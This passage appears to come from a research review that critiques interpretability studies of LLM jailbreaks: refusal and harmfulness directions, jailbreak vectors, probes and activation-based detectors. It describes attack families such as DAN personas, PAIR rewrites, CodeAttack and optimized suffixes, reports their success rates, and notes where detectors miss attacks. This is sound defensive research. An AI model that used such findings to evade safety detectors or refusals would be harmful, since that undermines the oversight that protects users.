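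A control in the same study helps address this objection, although Ball and colleagues designed it for a different problem. Transformer activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone, which can also inflate cosines. They built a vector from harmful requests in Italian and the same requests in English. This vector has the same baseline as the jailbreak vectors, but translation into Italian rarely works as an attack, succeeding on 0.6% of requests in Qwen and 3.7% in Vicuna 13B. If the baseline fully explained the similarity among the jailbreak vectors, the Italian vector should have a cosine of about 0.5 with them. Its cosines with them were markedly lower than their cosines with each other. The difference was smaller in MPT, but the Italian requests succeeded 22% of the time there, so they are a poor example of a failed attack. A vector for happiness, which doesn't use this baseline, had even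 lower cosines.

This rules out the simplest version of the baseline argument but not a more careful one. Most of the jailbreak wrappers add a lot of text, so the jailbreak vectors could resemble one another because each points away from short, direct questions. The Italian vector would not share this component, because an English request and its Italian translation are both short, direct questions.

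*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts and benign prompts are easy to tell apart in the activations of eight models, including base models and "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they stop refusing. A jailbreak cannot suppress refusals that an abliterated model would not make, so at least part of the trace in such a model must come from the text of the wrapper or the content of the request.

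Ball and colleagues' collection already included a better control. One of its attacks gives the model a list of rules that discourage refusal, and an inverted version gives a similar list that permits apologies and disclaimers. The inverted version succeeded on less than 5% of requests in each of the four models. A vector built from it would have the same baseline as the working attacks, and the prompts would have nearly the same length and format. If its cosines with the other jailbreak vectors were as high as theirs with each other, wrappers in general would explain the similarity. If its cosines were as low as the Italian vector's, the similarity would have to be connected with success.

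### The baseline in the steering test

The shared baseline also affects the steering results. Subtracting a − p from an activation is the same as adding p and subtracting a. Each of these interventions therefore pushes the activation toward plain harmful requests, which the models refuse.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the third coordinate of its activation is above 0.5. Plain harmful requests are at (0, 0, 1), one attack is at (1, 0, 0) and another is at (0, 1, 0). The first attack's vector, measured from the plain requests, is (1, 0, −1). Subtracting it from the second attack's activation gives (−1, 1, 1), and the model refuses. The vector transfers perfectly, although the attacks share only a low third coordinate, which any attack needs to succeed on this model.

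So the steering results are evidence that the attacks have a common internal effect. Successful prompts from several families seem to lack some component that triggers refusal, and adding it back restores refusal whatever the wrapper was. This suggests that there is something for a single refusal signal to measure. But the attacks may remove the component in different ways, and the steering results don't show whether they do.

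The effect also depends on the layer. When the researchers built and subtracted the vectors at layer 4 of Qwen's 40 layers, the attacks still succeeded 63% to 74% of the time, not much below the 77% for a random vector. Doing the same at layer 20 reduced success almost to zero. Information about wording is available from the first layers, so the model probably computes the component that restores refusal later, from the meaning of the prompt.

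### Taking out the harmfulness direction

Ball and colleagues suspected that the common component was a loss of perceived harmfulness. To test this, they fitted a harmfulness direction by contrasting the harmful requests with harmless versions that ChatGPT had made by changing as few words as possible. In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors had moderately high negative cosines with this direction. However, the direction may measure refusal rather than harm, because refusal directions are usually found in a similar way and adding this one made models refuse harmless questions.

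They then removed the component along this direction from each jailbreak vector. The residual vectors were nearly as similar to one another as the original vectors were, but they were much worse at stopping attacks. In Vicuna 13B, the average attack success rate was 48% after subtracting the residual vectors and 2% after subtracting the original ones. In Llama 2 13B, the rates were 58% and 0%.

The similarity between the vectors therefore comes mostly from parts that do not restore refusal. Cosines of around 0.6 would remain even if we removed most of the vectors' effect on the model's behaviour, which is a good reason to give the cosines little weight even without the baseline problem.

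The residual vectors also varied widely in their effects. In Qwen, the residual from the suffix attack still cut the success rate to 6%, and the residual from a rule against long words cut it to 3%. But with the residual from an attack that asks for a Wikipedia article, the success rate was 85%, higher than with a random vector. In Vicuna 13B, the success rates ranged from 10% to 71%. If all the attacks worked through a single mechanism, the residuals left after removing it should be about equally ineffective. The results better fit a mixture of one component that most attacks affect and others that only some affect.

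MPT is the exception. Removing the harmfulness direction there raised the average success rate only from 5% to 7%. The attacks on MPT may share some other component, or the direction may represent harmfulness poorly in this model. The researchers' examples of steering with this direction weakly support the second explanation, though there is only one per model. The Vicuna and Qwen models refused harmless questions outright, but MPT began with a disclaimer and then answered.

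### Predicting success on an unseen attack

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests and included the original requests, which gave 10,800 prompts. They ran these through five models and used an automated judge to label each answer as a successful or failed jailbreak. Then they trained probes to predict the label from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probes were linear models, small neural networks with one hidden layer, and small transformers.

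The main test used data balanced so that half of the attempts were successes, and every attack type appeared in both the training and test sets. The transfer test used the ten most successful attacks, nine for training and the remaining one for testing. The ranges below cover the three types of probe.

| Model | Accuracy on known attacks | Average accuracy on a held-out attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
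| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Accuracy was below 50% on many individual attacks. Nonlinear probes transferred no better overall than linear ones, so the failure isn't due to the probes being linear. The test was also easier than a test on a new family would be, because the training data can include attacks similar to the one being tested. For example, Gemma's ten most successful attacks include two that restrict the style of the answer and two that dictate its opening.

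Kirch and colleagues deny that jailbreak features are universal, but they acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect. There are reasons to doubt that the probes' accuracies support even this qualified claim.

The figures for known attacks may be misleadingly high. If one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the data contain equal numbers of both, a probe that only recognizes the wrapper can be right 90% of the time by predicting success for the first attack and failure for the second. Such a probe has learned nothing about which requests the model is inclined to refuse, and it has no basis for predicting the outcome of a new attack. Success rates in this study did differ widely between attacks, from near zero to over 90% in Ministral, so some of the drop between the two columns may come from probes that never measured anything like refusal.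 Accuracy within each known attack would show how large this effect is, because recognizing the wrapper doesn't help there.

A 50% baseline is also wrong for the held-out accuracies, because the test sets don't seem to be balanced. Each normally has 300 prompts, one for each request, which suggests that it contains every attempt with that attack. In Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful attack worked only 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be at least 86% accurate on every held-out attack. The probes averaged between 55% and 64%.

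At most 14% of the prompts succeeded, but the probes misclassified at least 36% of all prompts on average, so most of their errors must have been failed attacks that they mistook for successful ones.

The same reasoning may explain why probe accuracy is higher on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. The best attacks on it usually succeed, so a probe that predicts success for anything that looks like a jailbreak would do well on them, though it would do badly on Llama 3.2 3B. The higher accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the attacks on Ministral have more in common.

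### A shifted threshold or a different construct

If measurement invariance failed and a new wrapper raised all of a probe's scores, we would expect the probe to predict success too often. For example, if an attack succeeds on 60 of 300 requests and the wrapper pushes all 300 scores above the threshold, the probe's accuracy is 20%, far below chance, even if it ranks the requests perfectly.

A probe can have low accuracy on a held-out attack because it needs a new threshold or because it has no information about success. The AUROC within that attack can distinguish these cases. A high AUROC would mean that the probe still ranks successful attempts above failed ones and only needs a new threshold. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that what it learned from the other attacks is unrelated to success in this one. An AUROC well below 0.5 would mean that the relation is reversed, which would be the clearest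 evidence of a different construct.

As in any transfer test, the reference would have to be a probe trained on the held-out attack itself. The estimates would also be imprecise because few attempts succeed. In the best case for Llama 3.2 3B, 42 of 300 attempts succeeded, and with those numbers an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05. Less successful attacks would give even rougher estimates.

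Both kinds of failure occur in a related task. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on twelve attack families. The detectors use a model's internal signals. The researchers set each threshold so that about 5% of ordinary user prompts would trigger a false alarm, then reported the AUROC and the share of attacks detected for every family.

One family combines a template with an optimized suffix. On Llama-3 8B, the detector from *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family but detected only 0.2% of the attacks. Nearly all of the attack prompts scored higher than most ordinary prompts but lower than the top 5% of them. On Llama-2 7B, a small change in threshold increased the same detector's detection rate for this family from 11% to 100%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.6%.

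Other detectors ranked attacks and ordinary prompts in the wrong order, which changing the threshold can't fix. A linear probe trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts had an average AUROC of 0.938 across the twelve families in Llama-3, but only 0.586 for the suffix family. HiddenDetect, which uses refusal-related signals, had an AUROC of 0.09 on that family, so it nearly always scored the attacks below ordinary prompts.

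Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the examples that the *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* detector uses for comparison. When they replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with prompts built like the suffix attack, detection of that attack on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral 7B, the same change did not improve detection of the suffix attack, and it lowered the average for the other families from 47% to 10%.

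If all families produced the same shift, examples from one family should help with the others, or at least do no harm. But this detector detects unusual patterns rather than measuring position along a single direction, so the result is only weak evidence against a common shift. These experiments also compare attacks with ordinary prompts, whereas the probes of Kirch and colleagues had to separate successful attacks from failed ones. It is still unclear whether those probes had a ranking problem or a threshold problem.

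### An average shift and a prediction of success

Even without these problems, the two studies would not contradict each other, because a jailbreak vector measures an attack's average effect on activations, while the probes were tested on predicting which individual attempts would succeed.

Ball and colleagues include failed attacks in their averages. One of their attacks, which hides the request among harmless writing tasks, worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, so about two thirds of the prompts behind its vector were failures. Subtracting this vector still cut the average success rate of all the attacks to about 1%. A vector built this way describes the wrapper's usual effect and may not contain anything that distinguishes the successful prompts from the failed ones.

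Suppose a model's inclination to refuse averages 6 for plain harmful requests, every wrapper lowers that average to 3, and the model answers a request when its inclination to refuse that request is below 3. A persona attack lowers the inclination most for requests that suit the character, while a code attack lowers it most for requests that the model can easily piece together from the fragments. Both jailbreak vectors contain the average drop of 3, so each can undo the other attack. But a probe trained on the persona attack may learn to recognize requests that suit the character, which doesn't help predict whether the code attack will succeed.

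A probe that measured the inclination to refuse would work in both families. But training doesn't force a probe to measure it, because any feature correlated with success in the training attacks, including the identity of the wrapper, will lower the probe's errors. If wrappers also add variation to the activations, a feature specific to the training attacks may be easier to find than the inclination. Such probes could therefore fail even if the families share an inclination to refuse. The transfer of jailbreak vectors also doesn't show that attacks in different families succeed for the same reason.

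Kirch and colleagues' interventions show the same contrast between control and prediction. Their probes were unreliable at predicting whether a new attack would succeed, but what the probes learned from attacks did affect refusal of requests without any attack. The interventions used the probes to alter activations on 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Without intervention, the five models complied with 21% of these requests on average. Pushing the activations toward what the one-hidden-layer probe classified as a successful jailbreak raised compliance to 41%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 5%. The linear probe had smaller effects, with compliance of 28% and 15%.

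In their individual measurements, Chua and colleagues found that persona, rewriting and code attacks move the harmfulness and refusal projections in different ways, which also suggests that the average shift doesn't fully describe each attack. The attacks could still share a component that accounts for only part of what each one does. How closely the size of that component matches an attack's success is a separate question.

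### Attacks that use images

A study of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, comes closer to combining the two approaches. Adding an image to a harmful text request can make such a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) collected harmful prompts with images and subtracted the average activation on the refused prompts from the average on the answered ones. They called the result the jailbreak direction. The crossed design uses the same contrast.

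They computed nine such directions for LLaVA-1.5-7B, one for each combination of three datasets and three image types: generated pictures related to the request, pictures of harmful keywords, and both together. The cosines between them were all above 0.7 at the layer shown. Directions from different datasets don't share an average, so the shared-baseline argument doesn't apply to them. It may still apply to directions from the same dataset, which use the same text requests with different images.

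Projections onto the direction also separated answered prompts from refused ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and later layers for all five prompt sets tested. In two of these sets, the text was harmless and only the image conveyed the harmful purpose. Both text studies lack this kind of evidence, which shows that a common direction is related to the success of individual attempts and does not depend on a threshold.

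For the intervention, the researchers took the difference between the activation for the text and image together and the activation for the text alone. If the part of this difference along the jailbreak direction made up a large enough share of the total, they removed it. On one dataset, this lowered the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing a component of the same size along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Using a direction fitted on that dataset also cut the success rates of five attacks that use transformed, optimized or shuffled inputs from 64–85% to 9–15%.

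The direction might partly reflect subject matter, since the answered and refused prompts could differ in topic. Without a defence, for example, the model answered 92% of the requests about violence but 77% of those about harming animals. To check this, Wei and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each of five categories of harm and used it to defend against the other four. The average success rates were within 1.8 percentage points of those for the main direction, so subject matter seems to play only a small part.

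They also tested whether an attacker could jailbreak the model while avoiding the jailbreak direction. With full knowledge of the defence, they optimized part of the image to make the model comply while penalizing movement along that direction. If there were an easy way to do both, the optimization should have found it. This attack succeeded at most 14% of the time against the defended model. An attack optimized without regard to the defence succeeded 12% of the time against the defended model and 79% of the time against the undefended one. The test covered only one kind of attack on 100 prompts, but it is a more demanding test of a common mechanism than trying existing attacks.

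These results make a fairly good case for a shared shift among image attacks, but they do not extend to text-only jailbreak families, which the defence does not cover. The nine directions differ in their requests and image styles, and these differences are probably smaller than those between a persona and a block of code. Image attacks may also have a common route that text attacks lack, because images enter the model through a separate visual component.

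Researchers could fit the same kind of direction within each family of text attacks and measure how well it ranks attempts in the other families. Wang and colleagues took a first step by fitting directions for single languages, but they used each one only to steer the model in that language. The ranking test would need enough answered and refused attempts in each family to estimate the averages, but no new interventions.

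## Separating refusal from recognition of harm

A direction could rank jailbreak attempts correctly in every family and still measure something other than refusal, most likely recognition of harm. Refusal and harm recognition rise and fall together on ordinary prompts, so separating them is the hardest discriminant test for a refusal signal.

Most recent work on this test builds on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who read activations at two places in the same prompt.

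### Two positions in one prompt

The researchers first observed that chat models refused far fewer of the same harmful instructions when the template tokens after the user's message were removed. This suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, after the model has read the request. The researchers therefore compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt.

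Zhao and colleagues sorted plainly worded instructions, with no jailbreak, into the same four cells as the crossed design. Harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted served as reference groups. For each instruction in the other two cells, accepted harmful and refused harmless, they took the cosine similarity to the refused harmful group and subtracted the similarity to the accepted harmless group. An instruction with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.2, so it is closer to the refused harmful group.

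At the last instruction token, accepted harmful instructions clustered with refused harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions clustered with accepted harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, accepted harmful instructions clustered with accepted harmless ones, and refused harmless instructions with refused harmful ones. The activations therefore seem to cluster by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model refused at the second. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but only at the last instruction token did accepted harmful and refused harmless instructions both cluster by harmfulness in every model.

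Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering at the end of the prompt may instead reflect whether the model classifies an instruction as harmful. A model could accept a harmful instruction because it has misclassified it as harmless. The error would have to arise after the last instruction token, where the same instructions are still on the harmful side. This is possible because the model continues processing the request at the template tokens.

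The score also shows only which group an instruction is closer to, so a refused harmless instruction could be slightly closer to the refused harmful group and still differ from it a great deal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found such differences. One global direction captured refusals of harmful requests, but the directions for needless refusals varied with the task and lay within the clusters of ordinary harmless tasks. Linear probes could distinguish the two kinds of refusal from the early layers on. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.10 between the usual refusal direction and one fitted on harmless prompts, which also suggests that the two kinds differ. Clustering by behaviour at the end of the prompt is therefore weak evidence that they share one signal.

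### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues fitted a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. But adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so ordinary steering could not show that the directions have different meanings.

The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing should lead to different words. They put an instruction inside a question, such as whether a user's wish to make a cake could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes the request look harmful should now produce "Certainly", which would normally open a compliant answer. A direction that produces refusal words should produce "No". Zhao and colleagues summarize the results as follows:

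| Request in the question | Answer without steering | Answer after steering with the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (make a cake) | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmful (make a bomb) | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

These answers are typical, with some exceptions. The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing because it changed the answer as we would expect if it represented harmfulness, and a tendency to write refusal words can't explain the answer "Certainly".

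The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues infer from the unchanged "No" in the cake example that the direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. But the same direction changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", and it is unlikely that the model now considered the bomb harmless. More probably, the direction makes the word "No" more likely whatever the judgement is, in which case the unchanged answer about the cake is only weak evidence that the judgement stayed the same.

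For example, suppose the model answers "Certainly" when a request's perceived harm exceeds a bias toward "No". The bias is normally 2, and perceived harm is 0 for the cake and 4 for the bomb, so the model answers "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for the bomb. If adding the refusal direction raises perceived harm by 1 and the bias by 5, perceived harm becomes 1 for the cake and 5 for the bomb, both below the new bias of 7. The model then answers "No" for both, even though the direction increased the perceived harm of both. Using neutral answer words, such as "A" and "B", would avoid this problem.

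A more basic objection is that the reported refusal rate in this task is the share of "No" answers, but a model that says "No" to a question about harm has answered the question, not declined to answer it. Zhao and colleagues concede that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that the direction may work shallowly, by directly triggering words that mean refusal.

This concession matters for measurement because a tendency to write refusal words is narrower than an inclination to refuse. A model can have one without the other when an attacker dictates the opening of the answer, or when a question's format calls for "No".

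Zhao and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The harmfulness signal hardly changed, as we would expect if it measures recognition of harm independently of the model's behaviour. However, they say on their project page that fine-tuning had minimal impact on the models' "underlying beliefs about harmfulness and refusal". If the refusal signal also hardly changed while the refusals disappeared, it was not measuring the inclination to refuse in those models.

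### Judging harm and refusing across categories

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, reused the reply-inversion task with a separate harmfulness direction for each of 11 risk categories. They fitted these directions by comparing closely matched prompts, such as plans for growing cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. They then removed the part of each direction that lies along a general harmfulness direction, and used what remained to steer three models on about 100 harmless instructions.

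In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the instructions. The remainder for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. A model can therefore judge requests as harmful without refusing them. It is less certain that a model can refuse requests without judging them as harmful, because the refusal rates of 7.1% and 1.0% represent only about seven refusals and one refusal.

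Judging harm and refusing were still closely related. Across the 11 categories, directions that produced more "Certainly" answers also tended to produce more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. We can treat the three models as methods in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Across models, the directions' effects on harm judgements correlated at 0.89 to 0.97, but their effects on refusal correlated at only 0.59 to 0.80. Refusal in one model therefore correlated less with refusal in another model than with harm judgements in the same model, which fails Campbell and Fiske's third criterion.

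The result covers only eleven categories and comes from steering effects, not from readings of a signal. The models may also have learned different policies about when to refuse, which could produce low agreement even if the measure is sound. Still, the result is a reason for caution when applying a refusal signal validated on one model to another, since harm recognition seems to carry over better.

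### Three attacks, two signals

Chua and colleagues looked for the harmfulness and refusal signals in successful jailbreaks at the same two positions. The persona attack DAN preserved only the harmfulness signal, the rewriting attack PAIR preserved only the refusal signal, and CodeAttack preserved neither.

Of the three, DAN best fits the standard account. The model recognizes the harm, but the persona prompt weakens its tendency to refuse, and it complies. Zhao and colleagues describe some jailbreaks this way. In their data, jailbreak prompts had negative refusal scores overall, while harmfulness scores stayed high for some types of attack.

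PAIR is much harder to reconcile with the idea that the refusal signal measures refusal, because the model complied while the signal was active. So a low refusal signal can't be common to all successful attacks, at least when researchers read the signal this way.

The low harmfulness signal under PAIR does not seem typical of all rewording. Persuasion attacks belong to the same family as PAIR in the grouping used here. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies prompts by where their activations fall relative to the harmful and harmless groups. On Qwen2, it classified 75% of persuasion prompts correctly, so most of them still registered as harmful. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, classified 17.8% correctly. Either persuasion hides the harm less than PAIR's rewriting does, or the models differ.

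Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR rephrases harmful requests as something like educational or safety-minded questions, which the model represents as even less harmful than ordinary benign prompts. In that case, the harmfulness signal may accurately reflect the wording of the request but not its purpose. It remains unclear why such questions would activate the refusal signal.

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B are also less clear than those for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper says in one place that DAN and PAIR prompts on Qwen have moderate to high projections on both directions, but in another that PAIR makes the harmfulness projection negative in both models. If the first description is right, PAIR lowers the harmfulness signal on Qwen without reversing it, and the contrast between the attacks is smaller.

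CodeAttack's readings may be low because the model did not work out what the code asks for, or because it did so in a form that the directions do not capture. These explanations call for different remedies. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) discusses the same uncertainty for encoded prompts. Refusal rates cannot show whether the model has lost its representation of harm or fails to use it, so the paper also tested a transferred probe. When checked against prompts that the model could not decode, the probe passed on only two encodings, although a permutation test would have accepted fourteen. The paper withdrew the probe analysis and reported only behaviour. Chua and colleagues' code result has had no such check.

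The plots include only successful jailbreaks, which limits all of these comparisons. If failed DAN prompts had refusal signals just as low as successful ones, the low signal would be an effect of the persona text and would have no bearing on whether the model refuses. Many unsuccessful attempts were available for comparison. In the paper's main evaluation, the unmodified Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.47 under PAIR and 0.35 under CodeAttack, on a scale where 1 means full compliance with every request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a more informative design for persona attacks, varying the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions separately while keeping the request fixed.

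### Four directions as a matrix

Chua and colleagues also fitted both directions on the model's answers, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens. This gives two concepts, harmfulness and refusal, each measured at two positions, the prompt and the response. The result is the smallest possible multitrait-multimethod matrix. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the cosines look like this:

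| | Harmfulness, prompt | Refusal, prompt | Harmfulness, response | Refusal, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, prompt | | | | |
| Refusal, prompt | Low | | | |
| Harmfulness, response | **Aligned** | Near zero | | |
| Refusal, response | Near zero | **Aligned** | 0.27 | |

This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske require, in which directions for the same concept agree across positions and directions for different concepts do not. The matrix does not show this pattern at layer 12, where the cosine between the two prompt directions peaks. Chua and colleagues describe the four directions at that layer as a single entangled subspace, but "single" is too strong because the two response directions have a cosine of 0.45.

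Qwen also fails at layer 27. The harmfulness directions from the prompt and the response have a cosine of 0.31, and the refusal directions from the same two positions have a cosine of 0.30. Within the response, however, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of 0.69, so similarity at this layer depends more on position than on concept. At layer 12, the same-concept cosines are even lower, at 0.19 and 0.10, compared with 0.42 between the two concepts in the response.

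Chua and colleagues nevertheless report that the structure replicates across five model families at layers chosen separately for each. They say that the response directions separate consistently, while the prompt directions separate to varying degrees and least well in Mistral and Qwen. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures for Qwen, where the prompt directions have cosines of only 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers, while the response directions overlap.

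The response directions also have a problem, because they share an average. Let H be the average activation for harmful answers, B for benign answers and R for refusals. The harmfulness direction is H − B and the refusal direction is R − H, so H appears in both with opposite signs. If the three averages were unrelated and equal in length, the two directions would have a cosine of −0.5 rather than zero, by the same arithmetic that gives jailbreak vectors with a shared baseline a cosine of 0.5.

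The cosines that Chua and colleagues report are positive, so (H − B) · (R − H) is above zero and R projects further along H − B than H does. On average, a refusal such as "I cannot help with that request" therefore scores higher on the harmfulness direction than an answer with harmful content. The direction may reflect that the conversation concerns something dangerous, which is true in both cases, but it would be a poor measure of whether the text itself is harmful.

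The two positions are not fully independent methods either. Models normally refuse plain harmful requests, so the researchers obtained the harmful answers by ablating the prompt-side refusal direction. They note that the ablation served only to produce the text, which is fine if the activations come from the unaltered model reading that text. If the ablation were still active, H would lack the component along the prompt direction, R − H would contain it, and the two refusal directions would agree by construction.

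Successful DAN and PAIR attacks scored high on both response directions while the model was answering. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes the harm while producing it and that the refusal signal comes too late to stop the answer. But a high refusal signal in the middle of a compliant answer could equally mean that the signal does not measure refusal. Chua and colleagues also took each reading at the token where the signal peaked for that category of prompt, which favours finding a strong signal.

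### Choosing the layer

The separation at layer 27 looks cleaner than it would at a typical layer, because the researchers looked for a layer with this property. They scored each layer by multiplying four quantities:

The formula is (1 − |cos of the two prompt directions|) × (1 − |cos of the two response directions|) × |cos of the two harmfulness directions| × |cos of the two refusal directions|.

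A layer scores highly if different concepts have low cosines and the same concept has high cosines across positions, which is the pattern the matrix is supposed to test for. For example, a layer with cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 between concepts and 0.7 and 0.6 within them scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.30. A layer with cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 between concepts and 0.9 and 0.9 within them scores only 0.16, although its directions for each concept agree much better across positions. This is a sensible way to choose layers for the fine-tuning method. Using the matrix as evidence of discriminant validity requires a second step, such as choosing the layer on one set of prompts and computing the matrix on another. Even that would not show that the chosen layer is the one that matters for refusal.

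The attack patterns do not depend entirely on the choice of layer. On Llama, plain harmful prompts and DAN prompts have positive harmfulness projections from layer 12 to layer 28. PAIR prompts have negative projections in nearly all layers, and CodeAttack prompts stay near zero throughout. This is good evidence that the harmfulness readings are stable across layers. The choice of layer is a bigger concern for the refusal readings.

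Layer 27 of 32 lies in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues left out of their search because directions there may only affect opening words. In two of their 32-layer models, Qwen 7B and Yi 6B, they found the most effective directions at layers 17 and 20. So harmfulness and refusal separate best at a depth where the refusal direction may have become a direction for words like "I" and "Sorry". Zhao and colleagues' concession about refusal words fits this possibility well.

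The separation could be real but show less than it seems to. A model could represent harm and refusal together in its middle layers, determine there whether it will refuse, and only afterwards represent its planned opening words separately. The late signal would then pass the discriminant test because it measures the wording of the answer rather than the decision to refuse.

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also found the two concepts unrelated in deep layers, but strongly opposed in early ones. They fitted a "recognition" axis and an "execution" axis in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine between the axes was about −0.9 in early layers and close to that of random vectors in deep ones. Chua and colleagues' prompt directions never showed such opposition on Llama, and overlapped most in the middle layers.

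The method may explain much of the negative cosine between the recognition and execution axes. Wu and colleagues recorded activations on malicious and benign prompts, first normally and then with the attention heads that matter most for refusal switched off. The malicious-minus-benign difference is c in the normal model and s in the altered one. The recognition axis comes from a probe for s. The execution axis comes from a probe that separates the heads' effect on malicious prompts from their effect on benign ones, and those effects differ by c − s. The execution axis therefore contains −s, the reverse of the direction that the recognition axis follows. If c and s were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between s and c − s would be −1/√2, or about −0.71, even without antagonism between recognizing harm and refusing.

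Probes need not point exactly along these differences, so the calculation is only a guide. But it is a reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' suggestion, based on the early layers, that recognizing harm actively suppresses generation. The problem affects the deep-layer result less, because subtracting s would push the cosine below zero rather than toward it. However, two badly fitted directions would also produce a cosine at the random level, so that result alone cannot establish two working mechanisms.

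The choice of layer can also affect what a score shows about jailbreaks. In a forum post on Llama-3.1-70B, Hoffend (2025) reported that a harm-recognition score rose steadily through all 80 layers for plain harmful requests. For DAN prompts, role-play and instructions to ignore earlier rules, the score was positive in the middle layers and then fell before the output. A researcher would therefore conclude from the middle layers that the model recognizes the harm in a persona attack, but might conclude from layers near the output that this recognition is much weaker.

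### Position as a confound

Chua and colleagues computed both of their prompt directions by subtracting the average for 300 harmless prompts from the average for 300 harmful ones. They used the same prompts for both directions and changed only the token position, so the contrast itself doesn't establish that one direction represents harm and the other refusal. The support for those labels comes from Zhao and colleagues' clustering and steering results. A low cosine between the directions might reflect only the difference in token position.

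Position could have this effect because the model predicts the start of a fixed template at the last token of the instruction, and the first word of its answer at the end of the prompt. A simple control would be to fit a separate direction for an unrelated attribute, such as formality, at each position. If the two formality directions also had a cosine of about 0.1, the low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions would be no evidence of two concepts.

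Readings at the last instruction token are also hard to interpret because that token differs between prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* used a harmfulness direction at this position as a comparison for the refusal direction. In 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the readings, so the authors dropped the comparison. Among prompts with the same last token, harmfulness readings from models trained on the same data correlated 0.74 on average, within the range of 0.73 to 0.80 for refusal. In that analysis, the two directions were about equally consistent across models, and the harmfulness direction could not show what was specific to refusal.

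This may affect jailbreak families particularly strongly because a DAN prompt, a PAIR rewrite and a block of code often end in different kinds of token. A low harmfulness reading for code could come partly from a closing bracket or quotation mark.

Reading everything at the end of the prompt would remove that problem, but activations there vary in few directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations effectively uses. At the token where the template ends and the answer begins, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. At tokens within the request, it was above 33 in the three models with reported figures. With so few effective dimensions at the end of the prompt, unrelated directions can still have sizeable cosines.

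Reblitz-Richardson fitted directions for refusal and for moral judgement at this same token, so differences between the directions can't be due to token position. The cosine between them was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. For unrelated directions, 95% of cosines would fall below 0.41, 0.51 and 0.42 respectively. Reblitz-Richardson calls the first two results active separation, but both are well within the range expected for unrelated directions, so they show only that the test found no connection.

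Reblitz-Richardson exchanged parts of OLMo-3's activations between matched requests and measured how much of the model's response transferred with them. The effect on moral judgements grew as the exchange covered more moral content, but the effect on refusal levelled off once the exchange included a single harm direction. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore depends partly on perceived harm and uses little other moral information. About three quarters of what drives it lies outside the moral content altogether. Refusal in Llama seemed to draw on broader moral content.

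If refusal depends partly on perceived harm, the PAIR result is even harder to explain. An attack that makes a request seem harmless should also lower the refusal signal, unless something other than perceived harm keeps it high.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) came closer to fitting the two directions from separate contrasts. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, they applied three automated attack methods to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted the harmfulness direction by comparing conversations with harmful and benign goals on matched topics. For the refusal-related direction, they compared successful with failed attacks, which holds the harmful purpose roughly constant. The two directions were only weakly aligned, so the low cosine in other studies does not depend on using the same prompts for both directions.

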